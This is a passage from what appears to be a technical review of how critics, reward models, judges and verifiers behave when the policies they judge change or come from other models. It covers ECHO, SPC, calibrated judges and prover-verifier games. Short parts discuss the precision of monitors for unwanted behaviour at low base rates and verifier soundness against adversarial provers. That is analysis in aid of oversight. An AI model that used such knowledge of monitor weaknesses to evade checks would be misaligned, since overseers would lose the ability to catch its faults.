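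The reference judge may also explain the result. It gives immediate verdicts and belongs to the same model family as the smaller judges, so it may have the same biases as the immediate judges. A different, larger judge preferred the stories from policies trained by immediate judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best such policy began with the same line. A high reference rating is therefore weak evidence of good writing, but the mismatch between fixed-test accuracy and training results does not depend on whether the ratings measure human taste.

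### Written advice that goes out of date

Some newer critics write advice instead of giving a score, and the policy uses the advice to try again. Unlike a solution's correctness, the value of advice depends on the policy that receives it. The ideal critic of this kind therefore changes with the policy, even when its training signal comes from an objective measure of success.

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call their version ECHO. The critic and policy start from the same base model. Each training step runs as follows:

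1. The policy attempts a task, and the task's own scoring rule grades the attempt.
2. The critic receives the attempt and its grade, and writes eight separate critiques.
3. The policy makes eight new attempts, each with one critique added to the instructions.
4. The training program updates the policy towards the better new attempts, and the critic towards the critiques that led to them.

The critic's reward for one critique is

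$$\ln\frac{1.1 - s_{\text{before}}}{1.1 - s_{\text{after}}}$$

where $s_{\text{before}}$ and $s_{\text{after}}$ are the grades of the old and new attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising a grade from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. This keeps the critic working on small remaining faults after the policy has become good. With a plain difference in grades as the reward, the smaller model's results fell by 3 to 4 points on the two tasks that award partial credit.

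The tasks were shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and answering questions by repeated searching (DeepSearch). The table gives scores out of 100. "No critic" means ordinary reinforcement learning on the task's grades.

| Policy | Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Co-trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
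| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | SciWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SciWorld | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSearch | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

The co-trained critic beat the frozen one in every row, by an average of 8.3 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger. On SciWorld, using a frozen critic was much worse than using no critic. Co-training added only 11% to 25% to the training time of ordinary reinforcement learning.

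These gains are weaker evidence of staleness than they seem. The critic starts as an ordinary language model, and when it is frozen for the whole run it never learns to give advice on these tasks, so the experiment compares a trained advisor with an untrained one. To isolate staleness, Li, Jiang and colleagues would have had to train a critic with an early policy, freeze it, and then use it to advise a late policy.

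They attribute staleness mainly to changes in the policy's errors. To look for these changes, they collected failed attempts from early, middle and late checkpoints, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe what went wrong in each, and mapped the descriptions by similarity. In WebShop and DeepSearch, early and late failures formed largely separate clusters. In ALFWorld and SciWorld they overlapped, but the most common kinds of failure still changed. A critic trained only on early failures then has the same coverage problem as verifiers and discriminators.

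The co-trained critic's advice changed as the policy's errors changed. In WebShop, the share of critiques that pointed to a precise mistake rose from 13% to 42% during training, while general hints fell from 62% to 9%. In the late phase, a second attempt raised WebShop grades by 7.5 points with the critic's advice and by 0.2 points without it. Li, Jiang and colleagues don't give matching figures for the frozen critic, so they can't show that it became less useful over the same period.

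Advice can also become redundant while remaining true. Telling a shopping agent to "check the price before buying" helps only until the agent always does so. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) emphasises both redundancy and new errors as reasons a critic's advice becomes less useful. Advice can also become more useful if the policy learns to follow suggestions that used to be too difficult. Redundancy affects critics that give advice but does not harm a verifier, because its verdict on an old mistake stays right even if the policy no longer makes that mistake.

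Kim and colleagues tested how much the value of a critique depends on the model that receives it. When they gave the same draft and critique to a larger model, it followed the critique more closely and improved the draft more. When they used a larger critic instead, the critiques looked better on their own but improved the revisions little on average. This is good evidence that a critique's usefulness depends on the policy, although the study compared different models, not checkpoints of one model.

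Their training scheme alternates between training an 8-billion-parameter critic and training a policy of the same size, on creative writing and research reports. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the policy revises the draft once in response to each. A larger language model scores each critique by whether it names a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. After the critic trains on these scores, the policy trains to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. They ran three rounds and compared the result with one long round using the same amount of data.

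Unlike ECHO's frozen critic, the single-round critic was trained for its policy. It raised the policy's WritingBench score from 72.3 to 76.0, and the three-round version reached 76.7. On research reports, coverage of reference points rose from 75.2% to 76.1%. The three-round version did better on all six measures, but on three of them the gain was similar to or smaller than the spread between repeated evaluations. Human judges preferred the three-round version more strongly than the small score differences would suggest, choosing its writing for 36 of 49 prompts and the single-round version's for 5, with 8 ties.

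Even here, part of the gain may come from the policy's training data rather than from a fresher critic, because Kim and colleagues updated both together. In the single long round, all the drafts and revisions came from the starting policy, whereas later rounds used the improved policy's own writing.

Critics trained for other models also improved the same 8-billion-parameter policy. A critic trained for Llama-3.2-3B raised the policy's WritingBench score by 2.3 points and one trained for Qwen3-4B raised it by 2.8, compared with 3.6 for the critic trained for that policy. Most of what a critic learned with one policy therefore remained useful for another.

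### Late critics on early outputs

Co-training may hide a critic's narrowness without fixing it. A critic that is updated alongside its policy never has to judge anything far from that policy, so training can go smoothly even if the critic has lost the ability to judge all but the newest outputs. The HalfCheetah discriminators described earlier, for example, trained one agent very well but ranked another agent's behaviour backwards.

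The direct test is to score early outputs with late critics and late outputs with early critics. Few studies of language models have done this. Chi and colleagues report no such scores for their discriminators. Ma and colleagues added stored comparisons to their discriminator's data, but tested the discriminator on a student only one update ahead. It is therefore still unclear whether language-model discriminators trained on origin labels can judge checkpoints they never faced.

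*Unlocking the Critic* contains the most complete test of critics with truth labels. Li, Li and colleagues saved nine versions of their mathematics critic, from step 100 to step 900, and ten versions of the policy from the same steps, including a second step-600 version from a parallel branch. Every version of the policy attempted the same 512 problems 32 times, and every critic scored all the solutions. The table gives results for five of the critics, averaged over the ten policies. Ranking is the probability that a correct solution scores above an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. The third column compares only solutions to the same problem, so a critic gets no credit for recognising that a problem is hard.

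| Critic saved at step | Ranking, all solutions | Ranking within a problem | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.913 | 0.765 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.930 | 0.789 | 1.08 |
| 500 | 0.937 | 0.796 | 0.76 |
| 800 | 0.960 | 0.837 | 0.54 |
| 900 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.70 |

The step-900 critic ranked solutions best, even though nine of the ten policies came from earlier in training than it did. On solutions from steps 100 to 200, the critic from step 200 had a ranking score of 0.91 and the one from step 800 had 0.94. The later critic was better at judging early solutions than a critic from that period, the opposite of the result with the HalfCheetah discriminators. Truth labels should produce this pattern, because later training only adds examples of the same task.

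The early critics also did reasonably well on output from later policies. Nine of the ten policies came after the step-100 critic, yet it scored 0.913 overall. Its weaker ranking within a problem may reflect its shorter training as much as the change in policy, and averages over ten policies can't separate these two effects. The best threshold varied irregularly between critics, so a threshold chosen for one checkpoint of a critic may be badly wrong for another. These results come from one training run on mathematics with one model.

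An image generator that judges its own pictures gave the opposite result. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied a model whose language component scores how well a picture matches its prompt, and used that score as the reward. At every checkpoint, they rescored a fixed set of good and bad pictures assembled before training. When the judge shared the weights being trained, its ranking score on this set fell from 0.812 to 0.630, because updates meant to improve the pictures had damaged the judge. Unlike in ordinary co-training, no labels were correcting the judge as the generator trained.

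Freezing the judge preserved its scores on the old pictures, but it became less useful on new ones. As the generator changed, the rank correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of three outside scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan then tried updating the judge every 2,000 steps on the newest pictures, using labels from the judge itself. Each update brought a brief recovery, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. They succeeded by locking a copy of the judge early in training and having the outside models score one picture in sixteen. Keeping the judge accurate required labels from a source other than the judge, as well as fresh outputs.

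## Language-model critics on policies from other models

A policy built from a different model is usually harder for a critic to judge than a later checkpoint of the policy it trained with. Some of the critics that judge policies from other models trained against an opponent, as discriminators do, and others trained on a fixed set of labelled answers.

### A critic trained on planted errors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution to introduce an error. The other, the critic, takes the solution up to that point and classifies the last step as right or wrong.

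1. Several language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters solve a problem step by step, and the program picks one correct step at random.
2. The sneaky generator chooses one of five types of error and rewrites the step.
3. The model that wrote the solution finishes it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does.
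4. The critic judges the altered step. If it finds the error, it earns +1 and the generator −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

The critic's training data also include correct steps, so it can't do well by rejecting everything. The strict rule in step 3 should remove much of the noise that affects labels based on a model's own completions. But as in *Cooper*, one model writes all the wrong examples, so the critic could still do well by recognising that model's style.

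The best check is how well the critic judges real errors by other models. Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three sets of human-labelled steps, with equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so guessing would score 50%. Before the game, the critic had learned from about 21,800 written critiques of steps in one of these sets, PRM800K.

| Test set | Before the game | After one round | After two rounds |
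|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |

DeltaBench is the hardest test of transfer because it contains long chains of reasoning from models such as R1 and QwQ, whereas the solutions in the game were short and came from Qwen and Llama models. Accuracy improved on all three sets, which is good evidence that the critic learned more than its opponent's style.

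The critic's DeltaBench average rose only because it accepted more correct steps, however, and it became worse at catching errors. Over two rounds of the game, the share of correct steps it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, while the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

It is also unclear how much the competition helped. The first round used errors from a generator that had not yet been trained against the critic, and it produced 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained on ProcessBench. But on PRM800K, the second round contributed more than the first.

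A critic can get worse at judging other policies if it trains against a generator it beats too easily. In the second round, Chen and colleagues first paired the updated generator with the updated critic. The generator fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on this data lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%, possibly through overfitting. They then paired the updated generator with the original critic. The generator fooled this critic 32.5% of the time. They trained the final critic on data from this pairing and the first round.

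### Step-by-step critics guiding other policies

The same study compared SPC with two step-level reward models trained on fixed datasets, Math-Shepherd with automatic labels and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K with human labels. Each critic helped three policies solve the 500 problems in the MATH500 test. SPC checked each step as the policy wrote it, and the policy rewrote rejected steps up to five times. The two reward models ranked finished solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

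| Policy | No critic | Math-Shepherd | Qwen reward model | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0 | 52.4 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 78.0 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7 | 87.0 | 84.2 | 92.3 |

On the first two policies, the Qwen reward model did as well as SPC. On the third, which writes much longer chains of reasoning, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Choosing among solutions at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average, so unless the drop is due to chance, the reward model tended to score wrong solutions above correct ones. The DeltaBench results also suggest that such models judge long reasoning poorly. Math-Shepherd accepted only 7.7% of the correct steps there, while the Qwen reward model caught only 26.8% of the wrong ones.

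The results were reversed on the AIME 2024 competition, where the Qwen reward model raised the third policy's score from 53.8% to 63.3% and SPC lowered it slightly, to 52.6%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the Qwen model's gain amounts to about three problems. SPC also uses extra computation differently, for rewriting rather than ranking. The evidence shows that a step-level reward model can make an unfamiliar policy perform worse, but it doesn't establish that critics trained in a game transfer better.

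### Advice for a stronger programmer

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic with a fixed policy. The policy was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and the critic started as the same model. The policy writes a program, the critic writes an analysis with suggestions and a verdict, and the policy revises the program. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Because the policy doesn't change, the critic's advice can't go out of date during training, but it may come to suit only that policy.

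After training, the critic advised GPT-4o, which it had never worked with. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests after up to five rounds of advice. The untrained critic is the original Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Policy | Test set | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeContests | 7.9 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 30.5 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
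| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP+ | 77.8 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.6 | 19.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 32.3 | 35.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 77.7 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Averaged over the three sets, the trained critic beat the untrained one by 4.5 points with the policy it was trained against and by 2.1 points with GPT-4o, so about half the benefit of training carried over. On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic helped GPT-4o less than the untrained one did. GPT-4o was clearly the stronger programmer only on CodeContests, so that set best tests whether a weaker critic can help a stronger policy.

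The CodeContests results are encouraging. With the trained critic's advice, Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o each repaired about 10% of the programs they had first got wrong. The advice also led Qwen2.5-Coder to spoil about 11% of its correct programs and GPT-4o to spoil 15%, so the critic was only slightly more harmful to GPT-4o, the policy it hadn't trained against. GPT-4o may be better at finding its own errors, so the similar repair rates don't show that the advice was equally valuable to both. With the untrained critic, GPT-4o repaired 7% of its wrong programs, compared with 4% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

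Xie and colleagues also tested the critic on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The critic picked the correct answer in 64.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, although its reinforcement learning had covered only programming.

### A judge calibrated on four other models

The frozen judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* transferred more successfully. The company FuturixAI built it from a language model with about 27 billion parameters, adding an output layer that gives a probability for each of several named options. To score a solution, the program asks whether the final answer is correct, once with each order of the options, and averages the two probabilities. It then corrects the average, $p$, with two fitted numbers:

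$$r = \sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

The fit gave $a = 1.04$ and $b = -0.56$, which turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.36. It used 1,024 labelled answers from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku. These answers are part of PPE, a collection that *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced for testing reward models.

FuturixAI's researchers then froze the judge and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. Over the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074. This measure groups answers by the judge's stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers. The judge scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 95.6% of the time. The policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer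 key and 72.8% when it was random.

This success may be partly because the calibration fitted only two numbers, so it could hardly learn the four models' styles, and partly because the judge answers a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on who wrote the solution. But these features were not enough on their own. A comparison judge with the same underlying language model, prompt and calibration procedure took its probabilities directly from the model's next-token predictions, and its calibration error on the same kind of data was 0.141, nearly twice as large.

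One judge is a language model, and the other is a decision model made by training that same language model on general decisions, without reward-model data. When the researchers fitted new output layers to both models with the same labels, the decision model still gave better probabilities on three of four benchmarks. Its advantage therefore lay mostly in its internal features.

Better calibration had less effect on the policy. The comparison judge ranked answers almost as well, at 94.3%, and raised MATH500 accuracy to 75.5%. The 1.3-point difference between the two trained policies is within the noise of a single run.

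The judge also had two advantages whose effects the experiment can't isolate. It was about 15 times the size of the policy, so a strong model was judging a weak one. The judge and the policy also both came from the Qwen family, so the policy was more familiar to the judge than the list of calibration models suggests.

### When correct answers become rarer

The judge became overconfident when the researchers trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems it had mostly failed. The average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. In the main experiment, the judge had been slightly too cautious.

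A change in the share of correct answers would produce errors in both directions. In the calibration data, 36% of the answers were right. The main training problems were easier for the policy, which had solved about two-thirds of them in at least half of eight attempts. Suppose that the judge's scores for right answers have the same spread as before, and so do its scores for wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, moving from 36% to 17% correct should then change the log-odds of every score by

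$$\log\frac{0.17}{0.83} - \log\frac{0.36}{0.64} \approx -1.0$$

A stated probability of 0.50 should therefore become 0.27. The developers could make this change by subtracting 1 from $b$, and they would need to know only the share of correct answers. The subtraction would not affect the ranking, which had also become worse on the hard problems. A correct answer scored above an incorrect one 89% of the time on those problems, so the change in proportions explains only part of the judge's worse performance. The researchers propose refitting both numbers on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

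They tried this kind of repair on programming. Before any correction, only 74% of the programs that the judge scored above 0.9 were right. The judge's calibration error on programs was 0.142 with the numbers fitted on mathematics, and it fell to 0.090 after refitting on 100 labelled programs. They suspect that a judge can't detect some failures by reading a program without running it.

The same arithmetic applies to monitors for unwanted behaviour, though none of these experiments tested one. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of bad outputs and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are bad, about 91% of the flags are correct. If developers then use the monitor on a model whose outputs are bad only 0.1% of the time, about 8% of the flags are correct, even though the monitor still flags the same share of bad and harmless outputs. They would need to choose a new threshold or accept many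 more false alarms for every real problem.

### A fast teacher for one policy and a slow one for another

For a critic that supplies rewards, the spread of its scores also depends on the policy. As described earlier, Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model with perfect ranking can still train a policy slowly. The reason is easiest to follow for a policy with one adjustable number, $\theta_y$, for each answer $y$, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. The slope of the average reward with respect to $\theta_y$ is

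$$\pi(y)\,\big(R(y) - \bar R\big)$$

where $\bar R$ is the policy's average score. The absolute values of these slopes add up to at most the standard deviation of the scores. Low reward variance therefore means small slopes and slow training. One might hope that the slopes would soon grow. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too, which gives their lower bound on training time.

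Suppose a reward model correctly ranks three kinds of proof, giving complete proofs 0.90, proofs with a gap 0.20 and wrong proofs 0.19. One policy writes complete proofs half the time and proofs with a gap the other half, so its scores have a standard deviation of 0.35. Another writes proofs with a gap half the time and wrong proofs the other half, for a standard deviation of 0.005. The slopes are 70 times smaller for the second policy, although the reward model is equally accurate on both. Multiplying all the scores by 70 would help the second policy, but it would enlarge the first policy's slopes by the same factor. For this reason, Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

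In their experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, described earlier, they also measured how well reward models trained on other models' answers transfer to a new policy. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training prompts for which the policy itself had written the two answers being compared. The answers to the other prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Reward variance on the policy |
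|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback lost 17.5 points of accuracy when it judged answers from the new policy. Part of the drop came from the new policy's pairs being harder to judge, since even a reward model trained entirely on such pairs reached only 66.0%. Still, training on the policy's answers improved accuracy on them by 7.3 points and doubled the reward variance.

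In the last two rows, using UltraFeedback answers instead of the policy's own for a quarter of the prompts lowered accuracy on the policy by only 0.4 points and raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by 10.2 points. At least for this policy and dataset, a modest share of outside answers prevented most of the specialisation.

Reward variance predicted how quickly the policy improved better than accuracy did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's pairs. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, including the artificial one with perfect ranking and low variance, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

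High variance isn't enough either. Among the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested with several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and the lowest score on RewardBench. Policies trained on it improved the most by its own scores, but their true reward did not rise correspondingly. A developer choosing a reward model for a new policy would need to check both its accuracy and its variance on that policy's outputs.

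### The same answer in different words

A new policy may give the same answer as an old one in other words, and some reward models are very sensitive to wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of getting a score from a language model. An explicit reward model adds an output layer that turns the model's internal representation of the answer into a score. An implicit reward model uses the language model's own probabilities:

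$$R(x,y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the language model before training and $\beta$ is a constant. Both kinds can train on the same pairs with the same loss.

In a small test, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using only four answers of each type. Both kinds of model ranked these answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded with the same meaning, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly. The implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always preferred the answer that disagreed.

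The cause is how each kind of reward model learns. An update to an explicit reward model raises the score of any answer whose internal representation is close to the preferred answer's, and these representations tend to reflect meaning. An update to an implicit reward model raises the probability of particular words. Words that could fill the same place compete for probability, so making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely. In a simplified case with one-word answers and fixed internal representations, an implicit reward model provably stays at 50% accuracy on words absent from its training data.

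They also tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary data. For the chat tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish, so the wording came from another model while the content stayed the same. The table gives average ranking accuracy.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
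| Chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and programming | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on mathematics, the implicit models were almost perfect on similar answers but close to chance on another set of mathematical answers, so testing them only on familiar answers would not have revealed the problem. The chat results favor the explicit models less clearly, since those models also lost nearly 9 points on reworded answers, and the implicit models did better when the subject changed.

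Poor ability to write good answers does not explain why implicit models do worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this explanation with a puzzle that requires finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but could not produce a single correct route.

### Reward models and their relatives

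An explicit reward model's judgments also depend on the language model it was built from. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, then compared ranks because the reward models used different scales. Reward models built from Tulu, Llama or Qwen ranked answers from their own family higher than reward models built from the other families did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when they compared reward models with the same training data. Separately, training on Tulu's preference data made reward models favour Tulu's answers more.

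This bias matters most when a critic compares answers from different models or applies one threshold to all of them. In best-of-N sampling, every candidate comes from the same policy, so a general preference for that policy's family raises all the scores by a similar amount and changes few choices. This may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results so well across the 113 reward models described earlier, even though all the candidates came from Tulu and many of the reward models came from other families.

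Lineage mattered much more when the reward models were used to train a policy. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Most reward models from its own lineage raised this to about 60, the level of a comparable model trained without a separate reward model. Reward models from other lineages did much worse, even when they had the highest benchmark scores, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. A reward model also did worse if its training prompts differed from those used to train the policy.

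Malik and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that rewards vary little across an unfamiliar policy's answers. The test was also limited to reward models that divide text into tokens the same way as the policy, which excluded those built on Qwen. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the finished reward model.

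## What adversarial training certifies about a critic

The experiments so far tested particular critics on particular new policies. Game theory offers a stronger result, a guarantee that covers every policy in a class, including those the critic was never trained against. It applies at a saddle point, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. How useful the guarantee is depends on the game, and in a GAN it can be useless.

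### The guarantee at a saddle point

Let $F(\pi, D)$ be the critic's payoff when critic $D$ plays against policy $\pi$. The critic's training raises this payoff and the policy's training lowers it. Suppose that $(\pi^{*}, D^{*})$ is a saddle point with value $V = F(\pi^{*}, D^{*})$. Since the policy can't lower the payoff by changing alone,

$$F(\pi, D^{*}) \ge V \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ in the class.}$$

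The proof needs no further assumptions, not even coverage. The critic still secures at least $V$ even if a new policy produces outputs that $\pi^{*}$ never produces, or was trained specifically to defeat $D^{*}$. The coverage bounds described earlier give no guarantee in such cases.

Some games, such as rock, paper, scissors, have no saddle point in single strategies, and Arora and colleagues point out that small GANs can have the same problem. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 avoids this by letting each player randomise. The critic then becomes a collection of critics, each with a probability, and $V$ is the average payoff the collection guarantees. Any single critic in the collection may do much worse against a given policy.

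The payoff is also an average over outputs, so good verdicts on some can offset bad verdicts on others. And the guarantee requires that training reached a saddle point, which ordinary training may fail to do even when one exists.

### The critic that always answers ½

As shown earlier, a discriminator that returns ½ for every picture has a payoff of $-\log 4$, about −1.39, which is also the value $V$ of the GAN game when the generator matches the reference data. The constant discriminator therefore achieves $V$ against every generator without using the pictures.

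A much better discriminator can have the same certificate. Suppose it returns ½ for anything that could be a real photograph and 0 for anything else. It also forms a saddle point with a perfect generator, which produces only pictures that could be real and would do worse if it produced any others. Against a generator of pure noise, this discriminator's payoff is $\log\tfrac12 + \log 1$, or −0.69, while the constant discriminator still gets −1.39. Both meet the guarantee of "at least −1.39", so the guarantee doesn't show whether a critic rejects noise.

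The generator doesn't have to be perfect either. Arora and colleagues assume that a generator can come close to producing any single picture, and consider discriminators with $p$ parameters. They prove that a uniform mixture of roughly

$$\frac{p\,\log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

generators, paired with the discriminator that always returns ½, is an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing. If each member produces one randomly chosen photograph, the mixture amounts to the generator of stored photographs described earlier. The theorem replaces the logarithm in the payoff with a bounded function, which changes the value of the game but not the conclusion. They also show how to fold the mixture into one larger network, with a number of parameters that grows roughly as $p^2$.

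A discriminator output of ½ is weak evidence about the policy, because it may only reflect a poorly trained discriminator. Even if the discriminator is the best of its size, so that no discriminator of that size can tell the policy's outputs from the reference data, the policy may still lack most of the variety in that data.

Arora and colleagues tested small mixtures of five generators and five discriminators. On CIFAR-10, the mixture scored 7.72 on a standard measure of image quality and variety, compared with 7.16 for a single GAN and 7.34 for a single GAN with about as many parameters as the mixture. These scores measure the generators' output, and nobody tested whether the five discriminators were better at judging images from other generators.

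### Giving the critic something to verify

The GAN guarantee is empty because a critic can secure $V$ by guessing. With truth labels, guessing earns much less than the best possible payoff. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this to design a game with a more useful equilibrium in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The policy is a prover that receives a yes-or-no question and sends a message about it. The critic is a verifier that receives the question and the message, then answers. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. Their interests therefore align when the true answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

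Suppose a prover tries to convince a verifier that a number has a factor other than 1 and itself. For 8,051, the prover can send 83, and the verifier only has to divide. Because 8,053 is prime, the prover has no such factor to send. No prover, however capable and however trained, can fool a verifier that always does the division.

Anil and colleagues take two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can get it to accept every true claim, and sound if no prover can get it to accept a false one. Soundness is the property that matters for unseen policies.

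Approximate soundness can also limit how often a prover misleads the verifier. Suppose the verifier's average log loss on false claims is at most $\varepsilon$, whichever prover it faces. When it gives a false claim a probability of at least ½, its log loss on that claim is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. No prover can therefore make it misjudge more than a fraction $\varepsilon/0.69$ of the false claims, which is about 7% when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. For a verifier that always answers ½, $\varepsilon$ is 0.69, so the limit is 100% and guarantees nothing.

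### Why the verifier must commit first

Whether an equilibrium has these properties depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in which player commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. A strategy here is a complete rule for responding, such as a trained network.

| Order of play | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
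|---|---|---|
| Verifier before prover, with the problem revealed after the verifier commits | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, with the problem revealed afterwards | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then the problem | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Any order in which the verifier knows the problem before committing | No | The verifier adopts the rule "always give this answer" |

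If the verifier commits to checking factors, the prover's best response is to send real factors whenever they exist, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The prover will use any loophole in the rule the verifier commits to, so a verifier that anticipates the prover's response has a reason to choose a rule without loopholes.

The prover now commits first, and half of the claims are true. If its messages help separate true claims from false ones, the verifier will learn to use them and reject the false ones, which gives the prover a high loss. If the messages carry no information, the verifier's best guess is ½, and the prover's loss is 0.69. This is the lowest loss the prover can get, so it learns to send uninformative messages even when the truth would help it.

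With simultaneous play, a useful protocol is one of the possible equilibria. In another, the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends worthless ones, and neither gains by changing strategy alone.

Anil and colleagues nevertheless trained their networks with alternating updates, because the updates for the verifier-first game are often too demanding to compute. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so alternating updates can lead to the right result. They may also lead to a bad one, so a finished verifier needs a separate test.

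### Freezing the verifier and training the prover further

High accuracy during training is poor evidence of soundness. The verifier may have learned to detect a habit that happens to accompany its prover's false claims, and a different prover may not have that habit. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier, then continued to train the prover against it in one test and optimised the messages directly in another.

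The experiments used two small tasks. In one, the verifier has to determine a single bit from a symbol the prover sends. In the other, the verifier has to find the colour of a plus sign in a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares. It can process only part of the grid, so it relies on the prover to tell it where to look. The comparison verifiers trained with a prover that always helped.

The adversarially trained verifiers had a reported precision of 1.0 in three of the four tests and 0.99 in the fourth. The collaboratively trained verifiers scored 0 in all four. Both kinds accepted every true claim. Precision is the share of "yes" verdicts that are right, and it can't be 0 for a verifier that accepts true claims, so the reported figure is probably specificity, the share of false claims that a verifier rejects. Anil and colleagues also call it that. If the figure is specificity, the collaboratively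 trained verifiers accepted every false claim, and nothing in their training would have revealed the problem.

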